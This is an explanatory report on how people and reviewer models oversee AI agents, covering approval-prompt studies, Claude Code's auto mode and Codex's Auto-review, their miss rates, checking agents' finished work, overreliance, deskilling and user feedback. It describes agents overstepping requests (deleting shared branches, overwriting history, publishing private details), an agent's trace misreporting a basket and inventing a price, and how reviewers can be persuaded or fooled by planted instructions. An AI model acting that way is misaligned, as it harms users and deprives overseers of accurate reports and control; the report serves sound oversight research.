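Independent research has found that people can do considerably better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and the tasks that followed. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and 7 went beyond them, for example by reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

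In Yan's study, the group that approved or refused every action stopped 59.6 per cent of those that went beyond the request. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people using an ordinary prompt stopped 45 per cent of unsafe requests. The three studies differ in many ways, most notably in the share of actions that people should have refused. That share was seven of 18 in Yan's study and half in Hossain and colleagues', whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Bainbridge's account of monitoring for rare events would predict the lower catch rate in Anthropic's study, and dangerous actions are also rare in real use.

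The actions in Yan's study were also less clear-cut. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. They may have welcomed the call. Only seven allowed the public post about travelling. People can notice that an action goes beyond their request and still approve it, so these catch rates don't measure quite the same thing as Anthropic's.

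For a second group, a model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven actions that went beyond the request, but participants stopped 53.9 per cent of them, slightly less than when people reviewed everything. Reducing the number of prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people noticeably more careful.

The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Feng and colleagues recommend this interface pattern, but it worked worst, stopping about 40 per cent. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond their request. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control. Yan suggests that a rule screen should show which future actions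 an "ask" rule would send to them for approval, and how often.

Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone, so assignment wasn't fully random, but the results were similar among the first participants, who were randomly assigned. The rules group differed significantly from the group that approved every action, but its difference from the group with the reviewer model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

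### Showing the consequences

People can't refuse a dangerous action if the approval prompt gives them no sign of the danger. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", and the agent later asks to email a file called report.csv to that auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with raw invoice data. Someone who saw only the final request could read it carefully and still approve it.

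Hossain and colleagues used cases like this to test four approval screens. Each of their 80 volunteers used one screen to judge 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

- The ordinary prompt briefly described the action.
- The detailed prompt added specifics such as the exact file and recipient.
- The log added the user's original instruction and a list of everything the agent had done, in time order.
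- The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log but organised them differently. It put the user's instruction first and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps directly above the buttons, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Users could open the steps that supported this statement.

The consequence screen did not label the request as a violation, so users still had to compare the effect with the instruction themselves.

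| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving people more information produced most of the improvement, reducing unsafe approvals from 55.0 to 32.5 per cent. It also more than doubled the time per decision and made the work more demanding. Organising the same information around consequences saved about five seconds compared with the log, though participants found the two screens about equally demanding.

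The last reduction in unsafe approvals, from 32.5 per cent with the log (39 of 120) to 24.2 per cent with the consequence screen (29 of 120), is uncertain. Only 20 people used each screen, and each decided on six unsafe requests, so a few unusually careful people could produce a difference of that size. After allowing for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range that very probably contains the true effect, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The consequence screen is probably better than the log, but a larger study could find no difference.

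Detection did not improve when the violation depended on a chain of intermediate steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

A real product would also have to work out the consequences by itself. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. Users would get no warning of the violations it missed, and a clear but incomplete summary could make a request look safer than it was. The researchers didn't test how people respond to wrong summaries, which they say is a necessary next step.

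At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes. Few developers would accept that for routine commands, so a screen like this suits a small number of important decisions.

### How a reviewer model replaces the user

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now let a reviewer model make most of these decisions. The table compares Claude Code's auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, with Codex's equivalent, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

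| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that run without review | Reading and searching, editing files in the project, and actions that the user's narrower rules allow | Anything the sandbox permits |
| Actions the model reviews | Shell commands, web requests, use of external tools, and changes to files outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as blocked network access or edits to protected files |
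| What the model receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its actions and their results |
| After a refusal | The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way | The agent receives the reason, then finds a safer way or asks the user |
| When the system stops for a person | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews |

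Auto mode's reviewer works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the model examines the action again with careful reasoning and makes the final decision. The reviewer's rules cover more than 20 kinds of action, including destroying data, weakening security and sending private information elsewhere.

The model also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated versions of some code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode is designed to block this because the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible.

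The two companies disagree about what the reviewer should receive. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also withholds the results of actions, because web pages and files can contain malicious instructions. As a result, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up or invented the name of a job it is trying to cancel. OpenAI includes the visible messages and results, and lets the reviewer look up missing facts without changing anything. The reviewer then has more context but also sees more text that could mislead it.

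Both companies instruct their agents not to work around a refusal. Codex users can approve a refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse. In auto mode, Claude may ask the user about a blocked action. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, stay blocked whatever the user says, unless the user leaves auto mode or runs the command personally.

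Both systems rarely call on people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them, and the reviewer model examined the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. With manual approval, it would have stopped 720 times.

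### How often reviewer models are wrong

A reviewer model can err by allowing an action it should block (a miss) or blocking one it should allow (a false alarm). The table gives the companies' own figures.

| Reviewer and test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: 52 real actions that went beyond what the user authorised | 17% | – |
| Auto mode: 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic staff | – | 0.4% |
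| Auto mode: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Auto mode: the commands from the 1,053-tester experiment | 11% | – |
| Auto-review: artificial cases of an agent overstepping | 9.7% | – |
| Auto-review: real requests from OpenAI staff's agents | – | 0.9% |

The last figure is the share of user-approved requests, in a sample, that Auto-review refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since users also approve dangerous requests.

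The 17 per cent miss rate comes from 52 actions that agents really attempted, so it is more relevant than a rate from artificial cases. But it represents only 9 misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also includes actions that Anthropic's employees refused when prompted, so people sometimes catch what auto mode would allow. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

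Auto mode would miss fewer actions if Anthropic accepted more false alarms. The quick first check alone misses 6.6 per cent of the 52 actions but blocks 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage reduces false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raises misses to 17 per cent. If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, auto mode would catch about 8 of them and block about 40 harmless ones. Most of its refusals would be mistaken, but the agent would usually only have to try again, whereas a prompt would interrupt the user.

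Auto mode performs much worse on ambiguous tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that left the target or the level of risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions that went too far, partly because its reviewer doesn't check edits to project files, which made up 36.8 per cent of all the agent's changes. Among the actions that the reviewer did check, it missed 70.3 per cent of those that went too far, and its false-alarm rate was 31.9 per cent. Ji and colleagues stress that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they chose unusually difficult cases. Anthropic has also changed auto mode since that test in April. For instance, after the safety company Apollo Research tested it with artificial attacks, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the project, and its miss rate on those attacks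 fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

A reviewer model can also lack the information it needs, as people do with an ordinary approval prompt. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a user asks an agent to update a database with a standard command. In this project, the command also deletes three tables. Its wording doesn't show this, and auto mode allowed the command.

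Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records what changes. A reviewer model then compares those changes with the user's request, and Caper undoes the command if the model rejects them. In the database task, the file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so Caper blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and completed the update safely.

Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches inside Claude Code on 102 tasks with hidden damage. Harm occurred in 62.7 per cent of tasks with auto mode and 6.9 per cent with Caper. Both used the same model as the reviewer, so the difference came from the information the reviewer had. That model was another company's, so the 62.7 per cent figure doesn't measure Anthropic's current product. Caper has to cut off the network while it tries out a command, because it can undo a change to a file but can't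 recall a sent email.

### Should a model do the reviewing?

The case for reviewer models is strongest where people would otherwise click through prompts or turn them off. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers missed 910 dangerous commands and auto mode missed 116. Auto mode may lead people to run agents for longer, which gives the agents more chances to do harm. But at those rates, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions for auto mode to miss as many as manual approval does.

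Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which leaves less to review.

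People miss different things, depending on what they know and how tired they are, but when millions of sessions rely on the same reviewer model, a weakness in it affects all of them. Neither a better model nor a fuller record can settle what a user meant by an ambiguous request. For example, only the user knows whether "old branches" included those on the server.

In Yan's results, people approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a model had correctly referred to them, so letting the model handle routine actions and leave ambiguous or serious ones to the user isn't enough by itself. The design of the remaining prompts matters more as they become rarer. Someone who is called back after three refusals may have been away for an hour and has to work out what the agent was trying to do, as Bainbridge described in control rooms. A screen that restates the original request and shows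 the consequences of the next step would help, and 33 seconds is a reasonable time to spend on a decision that comes up a few times a day.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team Claude Code subscribers on 14 August 2026. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, except under a configuration for health data, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users can still select manual approval.

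In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps. Its published safety data cover only Claude Code, and a miss rate tolerable in coding may be too high for email, where mistakes are harder to reverse.

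## Can people find mistakes in finished work?

When an agent works without approval prompts, its user may look closely only at the result, such as a report or a price comparison. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find mistakes at this stage. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

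### Three studies of checking an agent's work

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks described earlier. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections and ten of twelve aquarium price comparisons.

In six of the price comparisons, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those users noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace, which listed three items in the basket, although the browser showed two. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many focused on the final answer.

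The second study therefore tested three shorter summary formats, which the researchers wrote by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A cited text gave the answer with links to screenshots. A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, along with the assumptions the agent had made. In each format, participants judged three finished answers, two of which were wrong.

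| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on all answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Cited text | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page, and a flowchart draws attention to the plan. The specification's lead is uncertain because each format came with different questions, and the specification's may have been easier. The specification also took the longest to check.

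For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight results, half of which were wrong. They used the new interface for four results and an ordinary trace for the other four.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
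|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to reject a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when accepting a wrong result | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), with a correction for small samples. The new interface saved 41 seconds, about two thirds of a standard deviation. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

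With so few people, the intervals are wide. The true effect on time could range from a large saving to a slight delay, and the effect on accuracy from a moderate loss to a large gain. The increase in confidence is barely distinguishable from zero.

The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. Accuracy differed slightly because they rejected two correct results when using the ordinary trace. The new interface therefore helped people find errors faster but not more often, and those who missed an error were more sure of themselves. The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the trace recorded it as met, even if the agent had got it wrong, so the checklist could repeat the agent's mistakes.

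### Why explanations often fail

Many researchers hoped that people would spot an AI's bad advice if it explained its reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the studies that seemed to support this idea, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded people to follow it raised their score. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

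Bansal and colleagues instead chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone and the AI scored 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation scored about the same, at 88 per cent.

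Explanations had no significant overall benefit in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easier to see.

One reason people don't use explanations to catch errors is that checking an explanation can take as much effort as doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies that tested this with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation highlighted the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

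The highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes, because following a line is much easier than solving a large maze. It did not measurably reduce overreliance in small and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than giving no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. People also checked more carefully when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

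These results suggest that designers should judge an explanation by how much work it saves the person checking. But every explanation in the maze studies exposed the AI's mistake to anyone who looked closely. An agent's explanation may leave out the mistake, and then reading it carefully won't help the person find it.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after they chose an ingredient themselves, waited 30 seconds, or pressed a button. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

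| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Designs that encouraged thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The designs reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests participants also rejected some good advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. Participants found these designs more complex than seeing the advice immediately.

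Sunnie Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with language models in a 2025 experiment with 308 people. A model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether the answers were right or wrong.

### Uncertainty and links to sources

A user can check more selectively if the AI shows which answers are doubtful. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than people or the AI alone. But no group saw the answer without the confidence, so we can't tell from the study how much the confidence helped. Buçinca and colleagues added a confidence figure when their simulated AI was unsure, and found no significant improvement over showing the explanation alone.

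The wording of an AI tool's uncertainty can also affect how much people rely on its answers. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool began uncertain answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. Such warnings can only help if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

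Evidence is mixed on whether links to sources help people find mistakes. In the 2025 experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Participants in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues sometimes did the same. One accepted a wrong result because the summary had supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of.

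A link makes it easier to check one fact, such as the price on a museum's website, but doesn't help the user find a cheaper ticket on a page the agent never opened. One participant noted that citations lead users along the agent's path, while another valued the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find. For a task such as "find all the recipes", a list of the places the agent searched and the gaps it left may be more useful than a link for each result.

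### When do people and AI do better together?

Ideally, a person who reviews an AI's work makes the result better than either could achieve alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 to measure how often this happens. The table gives the average effects as Hedges' g, where a positive number means the combination did better.

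| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something, such as text | 0.19 |

Working with AI usually improved people's results, but on average the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger, would have done better than the two together. The gain for creative work was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly different from the loss on decisions.

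Whether people and AI do better together depends on their relative skill at the task. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems reviewed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

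Showing explanations or confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. In this analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Those gains don't show that people caught more errors, because people can also improve by following an AI that is more accurate than they are.

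Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results in both comparisons, but this doesn't show that it caused them, and the researchers did only small checks on the agents' data collection. The finding does fit their earlier suggestion that people and AI should each do the parts they do best, instead of both making the whole decision.

People can also contribute without reviewing the AI's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Groups that pooled human and AI diagnoses did better than people or AI alone, because people and AI made different kinds of errors. Someone who sees the AI's answer first is more likely to repeat its error, so pooling works best when people form their own view before seeing it.

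If an agent is better than its user at a task, the user's corrections may make the result worse on average. The user's review can still be useful, because these averages may not reflect rare, serious errors or harms that the experiments did not measure.

### Does supervision wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user's ability to judge the work declines ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They apply Bainbridge's argument about control rooms to AI agents, reasoning that people who hand over a task get less practice at doing it, paying attention to it and questioning what they see.

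The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

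This is evidence from real patients, but it doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. The gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the patients in the before and after groups may have differed in ways the analysis missed. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

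A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the doctors used similar software. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
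|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after the software was removed differed significantly from its earlier results. The data make it unlikely that the experienced doctors declined as much as the Polish doctors did, but a smaller decline is still plausible. The software had not measurably helped the experienced doctors, so they may have relied on it too little to lose skill. The Polish doctors also still had the software for some examinations, and may have looked less carefully on days without it. Together, the two studies do not prove that experts lose skill.

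There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) summarises an experiment in which generative AI improved secondary school students' results during practice but lowered their scores in exams taken without it. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI help understood the code less well, were worse at finding faults in it, and weren't significantly faster. Someone who never learns a task can't check an agent's work on it.

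Other evidence is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite brain recordings that showed less connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but the recordings don't measure people's ability to find errors. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) asked people in three rounds how confident they were in solving problems and checking answers. Falling confidence may mean that people lost skill, or only that they came to judge their skill more realistically.

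### Can practice or automation solve the problem?

Besides rotating supervisors and keeping them in practice, Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to support or test their judgement:

- An interface can ask for the user's own judgement before it shows the agent's.
- A prompt at an important decision can ask what evidence would change the user's mind.
- An employer can plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them.
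- Software can detect when reviewers spend less time on each decision but approve just as many.

Planting errors would directly measure what share of them reviewers catch, but the system must then remove any missed errors before they cause harm. Tracking reviewers' speed is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure by waiting before they click.

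Some evidence suggests that people can use AI and stay in practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse after the help ended, but their results depended more on how much reasoning they still did themselves than on how often they asked. The paper recommends that interfaces encourage a first attempt or give partial hints. But *Managing the Human Fallback* points out that keeping a worker involved in a task that AI does better reduces output now in return for skill later. A hospital may accept that tradeoff, but someone who bought an email assistant to save time probably won't write every fifth reply to stay in practice.

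A more optimistic objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Nobody has yet followed users of agents long enough to settle the question.

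The alternative is to automate more of the checking. Mitchell and colleagues support this for properties that need no judgement, such as whether a total adds up or a booking has the right date. The argument for going further draws on the results of Vaccaro and colleagues, since a person who is worse than the AI at a task is often a poor judge of its answers. But an automatic checker needs evidence besides the agent's trace, or it can approve an invented price as the green ticks did.

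A checker also needs to know what counts as correct. Ticket prices at the aquarium varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation. One wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices. Software could check the arithmetic for all three, but only the user could say which calculation they wanted.

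## What does user feedback tell a product team?

A product team whose product handles millions of tasks can't ask every user what they wanted, so it relies on feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down, a rating or a written correction. Implicit feedback is a judgement the team infers from behaviour, such as copying, editing, retrying or abandoning an answer.

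### What each signal records

| What the user does | What the product records | What the team may infer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The vote and the time | The answer was good or bad | The user liked the tone but hadn't checked the facts |
| Gives a score, such as four stars | The score | How satisfied the user was | People use scales differently |
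| Chooses between two answers | Both answers and the choice | The chosen answer is better | Both are wrong, and one is longer |
| Writes a report | The text, often with the conversation | What went wrong | The user has misdiagnosed the problem |
| Corrects or edits a draft | The old and new wording | The draft was wrong | The user's plans or tastes differ from other people's |
| Retries or rephrases | A second request | The first answer failed | The user wants more ideas |
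| Copies an answer | The copied text | The answer was useful | The user wants to check it elsewhere |
| Accepts a suggestion | The acceptance | The suggestion was right | The user plans to rewrite it, or didn't read it |
| Leaves | The time of the last action | The user gave up | The user got what they needed |

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can give a product team very little information. GitLab's *Phase 1 DAP User Feedback*, a plan for the company's AI chat, adds only the rating (up or down) and the time to the existing record of a conversation. A thumbs-down on an email draft could mean that the assistant got a date wrong, wrote too formally or took too long.

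Product teams also have to interpret users' behaviour. According to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), people copy satisfying answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from open-ended conversations, even when they are satisfied. A team that compared copying rates across the two would wrongly conclude that its product was bad at conversation. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) studies mouse movement and eye tracking as feedback and finds that the length of an answer strongly influences what users do, so a user may pause over an answer only because there is a lot to read.

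Users who give up leave the least evidence. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about how they respond when a chatbot goes wrong. Several fix a flawed answer themselves because that is faster than explaining the problem. If they fix it in another program, the chatbot's log looks the same as a satisfied user's. The five participants with little experience of using chatbots for complex tasks often abandoned the conversation, and some didn't know they could give feedback.

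### Who rates, and when

Even if every vote were accurate, the votes could mislead a product team, because users choose which answers to rate. Suppose a product gives 100,000 answers, of which 10 per cent are bad, and users mark down 5 per cent of the bad answers and mark up 1 per cent of the good ones. The team would receive 500 down votes and 900 up votes, so about 36 per cent of the votes would be negative, although only 10 per cent of the answers were bad.

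| | Answers | Share rated | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90,000 | 1% | 900 positive |
| Bad | 10,000 | 5% | 500 negative |

The team sees 1,400 ratings, 36 per cent of them negative, although only 10 per cent of the answers were bad. It would see the same ratings if 36 per cent of the answers were bad and users rated good and bad answers equally often.

Trends can also mislead. If the team halves the number of bad answers, the negative share of ratings falls to 21 per cent (250 of 1,200). If it instead makes the thumbs-up button more prominent, so that users give a thumbs-up to 2 per cent of good answers, the share falls to 22 per cent (500 of 2,300) even though the answers are no better.

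Real users rate even less often than these invented ones. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent.

Users who give feedback may also differ from those who don't. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. Daily users were more likely to have used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who had worked with AI tools before were more likely to have written comments. Of the 78 respondents who had used none of the feedback features, about a third didn't know about them. The sample was mostly young and male and doesn't represent ChatGPT's users then or now, but the results illustrate how a team could tune its product for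 enthusiasts without meaning to.

Statistical correction helps little unless the team knows something about users' rating habits. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated selective ratings on a public dataset, using GPT-4 scores as a proxy for true quality. The raw average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their method groups conversations by topic, estimates quality in each group and weights the groups by their share of all conversations. Its estimates were off by 4 to 13 points with rough prior information about how often users give each kind of vote, and by 22 to 33 points without it.

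A simpler remedy is to have people grade a random sample of answers. If 10 per cent of answers are bad, a sample of 400 will usually give a figure within about 3 percentage points of that. Graders can't always tell what a user wanted, but users' rating habits don't affect which answers the graders see.

### Feedback inside conversations

People who never press a feedback button may still type "that's not what I asked". They mean to correct the chatbot rather than report to the company, but the product team can still learn from the message. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the sentiment of developers' follow-up messages, and found positive or negative sentiment in about 8 per cent of all turns, over 13 times the share that received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model's labels matched human judgement in 75 per cent of a sample. Conversations with negative sentiment were longer,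 at about 10 turns compared with 6 for those with positive sentiment, so a team that treats long conversations as a sign of success may be counting failures as successes.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined two public collections of conversations. In WildChat, people used ChatGPT models for everyday tasks in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare models. The researchers labelled the messages in 109 conversations by hand, using one category for praise and four for negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information.

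In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did more than nine in ten later ones. Other counts are far lower. According to Sharma and colleagues, *WildFeedback* (2024), an earlier attempt to turn such comments into training data, found feedback in about 4 per cent of a million ChatGPT conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) identifies criticism in 20,148 of 135,901 conversations, or 15 per cent. The WildChat figures are higher partly because Liu and colleagues counted every rephrased request and all their conversations continued past the first answer. Whether feedback appears common or rare therefore depends partly on how a study defines it.

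Praise was rare and sometimes came for the wrong reasons. In LMSYS, many of the requests that led to praise were jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules), and users praised the model to encourage it. A team that rewarded every praised answer would reward some answers to jailbreaks, and could also encourage sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy.

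### Does training on these comments help?

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), a model trained on such comments beat the original in up to 79 per cent of test cases. Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, using either the request alone or the request and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of answers. The table shows the scores on two tests, where higher is better.

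| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench: request only | MT-Bench: with complaint | WildBench: request only | WildBench: with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
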